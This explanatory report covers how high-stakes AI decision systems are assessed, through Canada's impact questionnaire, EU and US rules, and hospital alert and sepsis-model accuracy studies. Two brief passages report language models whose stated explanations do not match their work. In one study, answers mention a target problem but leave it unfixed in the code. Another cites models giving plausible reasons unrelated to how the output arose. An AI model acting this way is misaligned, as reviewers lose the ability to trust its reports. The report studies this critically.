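# Assessing AI systems used in high-stakes decisions: accuracy, explanations, governance and safety over the system's life

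## High-stakes decision systems and what an assessment must show

Hospitals, courts, employers, lenders and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets treatment, bail, a job, a loan or a visit from an investigator. Typically, a statistical model turns an organisation's records about a person into a score that influences someone's decision. Assessing such a system means gathering evidence, before and during its use, on whether it works well and safely enough for those decisions.

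These systems are common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a national survey that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found more than 60% of Americans lived in places where judges can consult a risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. US federal agencies declared 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them labelled "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That total excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

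Developers mostly judge the models inside these systems by how accurately they predict. Liu and colleagues point out that some systems with accurate models have failed to improve anyone's health, schooling or job prospects. The reason is the difference between a model and the system around it.

### The model and the decision system

In this setting, a model is a program that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A decision system consists of all the parts that jointly produce the decision: the model, its data, the threshold above which a score triggers a response, the screen or message that shows the result, the staff who receive it and the procedures they follow.

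*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an alert at Stanford Hospital that has all the parts of a high-stakes decision system. Every 15 minutes, a model combines 31 clinical measures from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient will soon get much worse. When the score reaches 65, the patient's nurse and physician receive an automatic message with instructions to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The message doesn't prescribe a particular treatment.

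To find out whether this helped, the researchers compared patients whose highest score was just above 65 with those just below, because the two groups should differ in little except the alert. For patients at the threshold, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in emergencies (a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest). The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the study found no significant fall in deaths. Gallo and colleagues also say that they tested the model, message and meeting together, and cannot tell which part was responsible for the result.

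Results elsewhere suggest that how staff respond to a prediction matters a good deal. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, a study of how to build hospital warning scores, reports that such scores have often failed to improve outcomes. Its example of a success, the Advanced Alert Monitor, combines predictions with a dedicated surveillance team and a fixed routine for following patients up. A hospital that bought the same model but did not set up the team would have a different decision system and could not assume it would get the same result.

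A system can count as a decision system even if a person makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the country's federal rules to software that replaces or assists human judgment, including software that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. A program that checks whether an applicant has reached a legal minimum age of 18 falls outside the rules because the check requires no judgment.

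### The parties

Epic Systems, the company that built Stanford's score, is the developer. The hospital, which uses the score to make decisions about its own patients, is the deployer. (The EU AI Act's *Article 7* makes the same distinction but calls the developer the provider.) The nurse and the physician review the output and decide how to respond, and the patient is the person affected. A regulator is a public body that sets rules for such systems and can demand evidence that developers and deployers have followed them.

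The developer and the deployer are often separate organisations, though one organisation can be both. Among US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 80% used models from the supplier of their electronic records, while 50% used some that they had built themselves. When the two are separate, an assessment has to combine what the developer knows about how the model works and where its training data came from with what the deployer knows about its patients and how busy its nurses are. Liu and colleagues warn that deployers often cannot rely on a supplier's accuracy figures, because those figures were measured on other people in other places.

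The people who check a model also need to be somewhat independent of those who built it. *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats that separation as best practice. The same chapter says affected people can explain the likely effects of a system and help set limits on what it may do. In practice they have much less influence than anyone else involved. Officials, doctors and teachers can act on a score or ignore it, whereas the people they decide about can only "respond, appeal, or contest", as Liu and colleagues put it.

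### What makes the stakes high

The stakes of a decision depend most on how severe the harm from an error could be. A wrong bail decision can put an innocent person in jail, while a wrong film recommendation wastes an evening. Reversibility matters almost as much, because an organisation can repay money it withheld by mistake but cannot give back weeks spent in a cell. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, by De Santis and Esposito, sets out an impact assessment template that covers both factors, along with the likelihood of harm and the population exposed to it.

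Using a decision system at scale changes the kind of errors made as well as how many people they affect. A careless clerk makes scattered mistakes, and a colleague will notice some of them, but a badly chosen threshold causes the same mistake for everyone it affects.

Another factor is how much power the decision-maker has over the person. Someone who needs a welfare payment has to deal with one office and cannot opt out of its software, whereas a customer turned away by one shop can try another. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider this dependence, along with imbalances of knowledge, status and age, when deciding whether to add to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the Act, outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights cannot be considered easily reversible.

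### Four outcomes, and what accuracy leaves out

A system that decides whether to flag a case can make two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error. An earlier validation study reported that, at Stanford's threshold of 65, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of deteriorating patients whom the alert catches) were both 20%. For illustration, if 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorated, the counts would be as follows.

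| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 true positives | 40 false positives | 50 |
| No alert | 40 false negatives | 910 true negatives | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it wrongly leaves unflagged. Accuracy is the number of correct results divided by the number of cases, which here is (10 + 910) / 1,000, or 92%. A system that never sends an alert would score higher, at 95%, because it would be right about the 950 patients who stay stable.

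This odd result comes from the base rate, the share of all cases in which the predicted condition is present, which is 5% in this example. When the condition is rare, accuracy depends mostly on the many easy cases without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models for fast decisions, gives a more extreme example in which 1% of items are unsafe, so a model that labels everything safe is 99% accurate but useless. Conversely, the Stanford alert appears to have prevented emergencies, even though on these figures it is less accurate than never issuing an alert.

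The base rate also affects how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose the same system is used on a ward where only 25 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and it catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of the others. It will send about 46 alerts, of which 5 are correct. That is about one in nine, compared with one in five on the first ward, even though the model is unchanged.

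The threshold is the easiest part for the deployer to change. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the system flags a person with characteristics x when R(x) > t, where R(x) is the risk score and t is the threshold. Lowering t catches more true cases but causes more false alarms. If a lower threshold flagged 200 patients in the example and 25 of them deteriorated, missed cases would fall from 40 to 25 and false alarms would rise from 40 to 175. Accuracy would drop to 80%, but the hospital might still prefer the lower threshold, depending on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted meeting and how many meetings the nurses have time for. The data can't settle this choice, so someone has to make it and be accountable for it.

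### The lifecycle

Errors can enter a decision system long before or after anyone chooses a threshold. The system's lifecycle runs from the choice of a purpose to withdrawal, and published versions divide it differently. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle*, an Australian government model, has eight steps from design to decommissioning, while ISO/IEC (2023), an international standard for the data in AI systems, has ten stages, starting with the idea. The table gives a plain version, with a typical failure at each stage.

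| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The team predicts something easy to record, such as medical costs, in place of what matters, such as illness. |
| Data | The records contain too few of the people whom the system will later judge. |
| Model building | One model covers groups in whom the same signs mean different things. |
| Testing | The test cases differ from the real ones, or the chosen measure hides the costly errors. |
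| Threshold and procedure | The system sends more alerts than staff can handle. |
| Approval | Nobody with the authority to refuse looks at the evidence. |
| Use | Staff ignore the output, or follow it without thinking. |
| Change | The deployer applies the system to new people or a new task and relies on the old tests. |
| Withdrawal | The organisation has no other way to make the decision, so a bad system stays. |

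The same problem can arise at different stages of building a system and need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model rates women too low also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve. It learns from human assessors' ratings of past candidates, and the added ratings contain the same prejudice.

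Mistakes of purpose are especially hard to catch because later tests tend not to check whether the chosen outcome is the right one. For example, a child-welfare office deciding which reports to investigate needs to know how much danger each child would face without intervention. But its records include children whom staff helped, many of whom did well because of that help. A model trained on all the records will rate similar children as low-risk, and the office will then leave them alone. The records yield E[Y | X], the average outcome Y for children with characteristics X under past decisions, but the office needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without intervention. One remedy is to train the model only on cases where staff did not intervene. This works if the records cover the reasons why staff intervened, and if staff left at least some children of every kind alone.

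Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether large language models, which analysts now use to write prediction code, would detect the problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint, the six older models never produced code for the right target in child welfare or healthcare, while the five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of healthcare answers. Prompts that spelled out the target, the assumption and the method raised the rate to 99–100%. More troubling for reviewers, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers given without a hint mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code.

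Late in the lifecycle, the difficulty is deciding when a changed system counts as a new one. The Government of Canada requires a fresh impact assessment when a department extends a system to a different population or service, but exempts security patches and retraining that does not significantly alter what the system can do.

### The questions an assessment must answer

High accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for AI in critical settings, as De Santis and Esposito say. NIST likewise calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable, and wants deployment decisions to be based on an assessment of the system in its context. In practice, that assessment means answering six questions.

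An assessment must show how well the system predicts and who bears its errors. This requires counts like those in the table of outcomes, taken from the deployer's own cases at the threshold the deployer plans to use. The counts must cover each group of people as well as the total, because two systems with identical totals can differ completely in whom they wrongly flag. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. For all or most of their models, the shares were 71% and 57%.

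An assessment must show whether the system's outputs can be explained and challenged. A nurse needs to know what set off an alert to act on it sensibly, and a person who loses a benefit needs reasons specific enough to dispute. The assessment must also show what harm a failure can cause, including failures that no accuracy test will find, such as a correct alert that goes to a nurse whose shift has ended.

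An assessment must show who approved the system and who can stop it. Three-quarters of the hospitals surveyed named more than one body as accountable for evaluating their models, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Several bodies may check each model, or each may leave the difficult decisions to another, and a survey of this kind cannot show which.

An assessment must show whether the system still works after testing ends, because patients, staff habits and record-keeping all change. About 79% of the hospitals evaluated or monitored at least some of their models in use, and 58% did so for all or most of them.

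## Rating the risk before a system is built or bought

When an organisation first proposes a decision system, it knows what the system is for, whom it will affect and roughly what data it will use, but it has no alerts to count or errors to compare between groups. A risk rating uses those early facts to set the level of scrutiny. A tool that sorts the post gets a quick look, while one that can stop someone's income gets outside reviewers and needs a senior official's signature. The rating is not evidence that a system is safe, but one that is too low removes checks that might have found a fault.

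### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must use the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, to rate any system that makes or supports an official decision about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments are run, gives the scoring rules on its page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

A department answers 65 questions about risk, and each answer carries points. Questions about data contribute up to 55 points, and questions about the impact of the decision up to 52. Questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision account for the other 62. The raw impact score is the sum of these points, out of a maximum of 169.

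The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, such as whom it consulted and whether people can challenge a decision, for up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of those points (61.6), it deducts 15% from the raw score to get the final score. Otherwise, the final score equals the raw score. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level.

The deduction can lower a system's level if its score is near a boundary. A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction reduces it to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The table lists the main duties at each level, from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

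| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | What clients receive | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Can be automatic | A general published explanation | None |
| II | 26–50% | One expert | Can be automatic | Notice, and reasons for any refusal | None |
| III | 51–75% | One expert | A person | As Level II, plus published details of the system | Head of the department |
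| IV | 76–100% | Two experts | A person | As Level III | Treasury Board |

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, to check their answers against the finished system. They publish the second version and must review it on a schedule and after significant changes.

### Scoring a welfare-screening tool

Suppose a benefits department wants a model that scores new welfare claims for signs of fraud. Claims above a threshold go to an investigator, and the claimant gets no money until the investigator has finished. One branch of the department both builds and uses the model, and the model is simple enough to explain.

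Two published assessments list the points for each answer under an earlier version of the questionnaire, when the maximum raw score on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scale was 126. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department, covers tools that sort work-permit applications. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts unemployment insurance files. The example below uses the points from these assessments and assumes that the four-step ratings of harm, reversibility and duration run from 1 to 4 points, which fits the maximum for that part of the form.

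| Part of the questionnaire | Cautious answers | Points | Generous answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Late service without the tool; public scrutiny; very high stakes | 9 | Late service without the tool | 2 |
| Decision | Social assistance | 1 | Social assistance | 1 |
| Automation | Supports an officer; involves judgement | 6 | Supports an officer; no judgement | 2 |
| Reversibility and duration | Likely reversible; lasts months | 4 | Reversible; brief | 2 |
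| Effects on people and the environment | High for income and dignity; moderate for rights and health; little for the environment | 11 | Little to none throughout | 5 |
| Data | Personal data from several sources, linked to other systems | 18 | The same | 18 |
| Total | | 49 (39%, Level II) | | 30 (24%, Level I) |

The columns have the same answers about the data and differ only on matters of judgement. Answering "yes" to the question about vulnerable clients would raise the cautious total further, though neither published form shows by how much. With the generous answers, no expert reviews the system and claimants get no notice that a model is involved.

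### Three other designs

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, uses four functions instead of points or levels. As De Santis and Esposito describe them, an organisation maps the intended use and its setting, measures the risks, manages them with controls, and governs the work throughout, which covers oversight and responsibility. For the welfare tool, mapping would reveal the delayed payments, measuring would produce error rates for different claimants, and managing might mean paying people while an investigator checks. The framework is useful to a team that wants to find problems, but because it is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, other teams can satisfy it easily.

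The EU AI Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. A system is generally high-risk if its purpose appears on a list that covers areas such as hiring, credit, education, policing, border control and access to public benefits. The welfare tool would probably be high-risk regardless of what its owners thought of the stakes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task. The developer judges whether the exemption applies, but a system that profiles individuals can't use it.

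Public bodies and some private deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. In it, they describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs. With De Santis and Esposito's template, the assessor finishes by judging the system acceptable, acceptable with conditions, or unacceptable. A questionnaire that yields only a level does not include this judgment, so a Canadian department can meet every Level IV duty without recording whether the system should exist.

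None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It classifies an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

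Under the "principal basis" wording, an agency could argue that a score only informs its staff and so falls outside the definition. Canada's rules don't allow that argument, because departments there must rate any tool that assists judgement. Some agencies do read the label broadly. The Department of Veterans Affairs applies it to a tool that fills in answers on toxic-exposure forms for claims staff, according to the benefits news site MyMilitaryBenefits.

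The memorandum does not bind private companies. A U.S. Senate bill that would require them to assess their systems, *S. 2164* (2025), went to committee in June 2025. Some states have acted on their own. California's privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 that require risk assessments from businesses using automated technology for significant decisions. The businesses' duties to consumers under these rules start on 1 January 2027. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring impact assessments, but in 2025 it postponed the date the law would take effect.

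Britain has no comparable statute. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for one, with a new regulator and duties graded by risk. The committee also complained that developers are too free to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot the danger. This is a problem for every design described here, because a department buying a finished product may have to rate a model whose faults only the seller could know about.

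### What departments write in the forms

Canada publishes its completed assessments, so readers can check them. One from Employment and Social Development Canada covers a model that predicts whether recalculating an insurance claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close files where it expects no change. Staff answered "no" when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high. The system scored 30 out of 126 points, or 24%, which is Level I. Answering "yes" to the question about stakes would have added 4 points and raised the score to 27%, which is Level II and requires an expert review and notice to claimants.

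Staff gave thin reasons for their ratings in the form. They justified the ratings for how long the effects would last, for rights, and for equality and privacy by pasting in the same paragraph about cutting the backlog and freeing officers for other work. They did identify the worst case, in which the department closes the file of a person who is owed a higher benefit. They also reported that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly "at a rate of 90%", but didn't make clear whether that is the share of closed files that were right to close or the share of unchanged files that the model found. If it is the first, one closed file in ten would be a mistake. Staff also contradicted themselves, saying that the system connects to other IT systems and later taking a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other.

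The work-permit tools scored 52, or 41%, even though they follow rules written by staff, use no machine learning and can only approve eligibility or pass a case to an officer. IRCC called the stakes very high, yet rated every listed effect on people as little to none because the tools cannot refuse anyone. It also took no points for secrecy, which is literally correct because the algorithm is not a trade secret, but it says on the same form that it may withhold the rules from the public. The tools received the stricter rating despite being gentler, mainly because a different team gave different answers to the questions that require judgement.

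Two studies of other Canadian forms found similar weaknesses. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined an assessment of visa sorting and found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. A department can therefore finish most of the form without explaining how the system might go wrong. These are individual forms, chosen by researchers or for their subject, so they can't show how common poor answers are.

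In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register, a public inventory separate from the impact assessments. Most entries covered what a tool does and who built it, but they tended to omit the discretion and training of the staff who run it. The study examined only the descriptions, not the systems themselves, so departments may hold the missing details, but an outsider trying to check a risk rating has only the published text.

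### Marking your own work

In all of these designs, the people who want the system supply most of the answers about its risks. They have reasons to understate the risks, since a lower risk level means less work and an earlier launch. A completed form also has some value whatever its quality. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early paper on the Canadian tool, lists among the merits of impact assessments evidence of due diligence that can limit liability.

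Canada's arrangements do little to counter this. An earlier version of the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, took at least 35 minutes, stored nothing centrally, and let staff run it as often as they liked. A team could see which answer would lower its risk rating by a level before publishing anything. There is no evidence that teams do this, but a reader of the final form would be unable to tell. The current instructions also require staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer, so a department that has found out less about its system can end up with a lower rating.

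Peer review is the main check on a system's risk rating. Reviewers from Canada's foreign ministry examined one immigration model, and IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* lists validating the impact assessment among their tasks. However, departments choose their own reviewers (Government of Canada, 2025), and only systems rated Level II to IV need a review, although Level I ratings are the most likely to be too low. Having someone outside the project check a random sample of Level I forms would close that gap with little extra work.

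The team responsible for the tool calls it a work in progress, according to World Privacy Forum (2024), and the Secretariat has revised its questions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) drops the bare question about very high stakes. Departments must now consider how badly people would be affected if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, and whether any input might stand in for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. These questions are better because a reviewer can test the answers against data, although the project team still answers them first.

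### When nobody knows the likelihood

Many risk assessments calculate risk as likelihood × severity. This works for house fires because insurers have long records of how often houses burn, but a new decision system has no such record. De Santis and Esposito's template for the EU assessment offers the likelihood ratings "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", and a team that has never run the system has little basis for choosing among them.

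Turning the words into numbers makes the problem worse. If a team scores each scale from 1 to 3, an unlikely but severe harm gets 1 × 3 = 3, and a likely but minor one gets 3 × 1 = 3. The matrix then gives a small chance of leaving a family without food the same rating as a frequent nuisance. The scores only put the levels in order. They don't show that a severe harm is three times as bad as a minor one. If the team had scored severity as 1, 10 and 100 instead, the order of its risks could change even though the system was the same.

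Trials give limited evidence about rare failures. If a system handles n independent cases without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A trial of 300 claims with no serious failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 500 failures among 50,000 claims. Before the system is built, there are no trial results to put an upper limit on the failure rate. It is therefore sensible to base the first rating on the worst credible harm and how hard it would be to undo, and to lower the rating only when evidence from use justifies it. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for the states of a system that can lead to harm, can help identify the worst credible harm.

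Canada's questionnaire avoids the multiplication because it has no question about likelihood. But because it adds points, low scores in some areas can keep the total low even when the possible harm in another is disastrous. If the welfare tool, with the cautious answers, had "very high", irreversible and perpetual effects on rights, dignity, health and income, its total would rise from 49 to 59, or 47% of the maximum, and it would stay at Level II before any points for vulnerable clients. On the example's assumptions, moving from "little" to "very high" impact on health adds 3 points, while a link to another IT system adds 4. A rule that one very high rating puts the whole system at Level III or above would fix this without changing any of the questions.

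### General-purpose models

Risk ratings were developed for tools built to do a single task. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that these ratings poorly suit bodies such as police forces now that staff can use general-purpose models, which attempt any task described in words.

Their case rests on how developers build narrow tools. To train a model that predicts reoffending, a team has to define the task, collect labelled examples and count errors. Those steps also produce most of what an assessor needs: an error rate, a breakdown by ethnicity or age, and a list of inputs to examine.

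A police force that prompts a general-purpose model to summarise a witness statement skips all of that. There is no agreed definition of a correct summary, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true. Bias is harder to measure in free text than in yes-or-no predictions. The model will give fluent reasons for its output whether or not they describe how it produced that output. Because a new use takes only a new prompt, uses can multiply faster than anyone can assess them. Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use of such models in policing until there is adequate evidence, and setting up a national body to produce it.

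Canada's revised form supports them on one point. Departments must state whether their model is "generative", but the form's examples are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, two old statistical methods for sorting cases into categories. This use of the term is technically correct, but it is little help to an official assessing a system that writes prose.

An assessor should rate the proposed use and leave the model's other abilities aside. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), published in February 2026, did this for the department's Claim Summary Tool, which condenses medical and service records for staff who decide disability claims. The tool has one job, and each summary links to the original documents. Testers could have experienced staff list the facts that matter in a few hundred files, then count how many the summaries omit or distort, separately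 for different groups of veterans. That would give an error rate for this job, even if the model can also do others.

Relins and Birks anticipate part of this reply. They argue that a model's learned biases and its ability to produce plausible reasons carry over into any product built on it, even one presented as narrow. That is a good reason to test the finished tool and distrust its label, but it doesn't show that such a test is impossible. The reply is strongest where the output is a category or a short list of facts, and weakest for open-ended analysis, where experts may disagree about what a good answer contains. Their point about cost holds in both cases. The developer of a narrow tool had to measure errors to build it, whereas a deployer of a general-purpose model will measure them only if a rule, or someone with the power to refuse approval, requires it.

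## What accuracy figures measure and what they miss

Developers often summarize how well a model predicts with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It measures how well the model ranks people, but a deployer needs to know more than that. Models that predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, are good examples of what else matters because outside researchers have tested them repeatedly and published the results.

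### Five measures

In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of people with the condition whom the system flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged people who have the condition |
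| AUROC | P(score of a random positive > score of a random negative) | How well the scores rank people; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
| Calibration | P(condition, given a predicted risk of p) = p | Whether 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. A nurse who receives an alert doesn't know which group the patient is in, so the figure the nurse can use is positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged patient has the condition. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, it equals sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)), so it falls as the condition gets rarer.

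A model can rank people well and still give them the wrong probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) test ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It ranked 894 women from outside its training data well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the number who had cancer was 23% higher than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, since the women would stay in the same order, but no woman would then reach the 10% risk at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

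### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation, which covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They found an AUROC of 0.63, which means that given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time.

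Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the hospital's threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays, or 7% of the total. These rates give the following counts per 1,000 stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
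|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

About one in eight alerts was correct, and the model raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its overall accuracy at this threshold was 80%, lower than the 93% a model would have achieved by never raising an alert, since only 7% of patients had sepsis.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The company also said that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also miss more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

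A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and dropped scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted.

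The model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its predictions were made. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. The AUROC was 0.87 using predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and treatments. A model that does this can score well on past records while giving doctors little new information.

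### Results from other hospitals

Studies at other sites found results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic answered that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and pointed to newer results for its current model.

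Those results come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own records. Version 2 outperformed the original in all four, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis. The 2021 figures therefore no longer describe Epic's current product, though more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

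The table gives the version 2 results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

| Health system | Sepsis rate in the test | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

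MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital copying another's could get far more or far fewer alerts than it planned for.

The test design also affects these figures. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores then. In Michigan, that removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or 42% of all cases. An early warning could hardly have helped people who arrived with sepsis, but a manager who reads "60%" may not realise they were left out.

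Accuracy figures also depend on what is counted. The table counts each hospital visit as one case, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%. Unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within that time.

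Changing the definition of the condition can change a model's measured accuracy, even when the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one used to train the model and 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reports.

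Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. In the same study, 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under the training definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals, the first Epic model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The mix of patients probably helps explain this, because it is harder to pick out the patient with sepsis on a ward where everyone is very ill.

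Some models perform well at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model built at Duke Health, at four emergency department sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 across 205,005 visits. But performance often drops at a new site. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues) reviewed models for intensive care and found that AUROC fell by 0.037 on average in outside data, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies.

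Even at Summa, many alerts could be wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.177 and 0.252. Some researchers prefer this measure for rare conditions because they think AUROC makes a model look too good. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that AUROC correctly measures ranking, while the area under the precision-recall curve mixes ranking with the base rate and ignores true negatives. A hospital can avoid this dispute by asking for the predictive value itself.

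### Predicting the wrong thing

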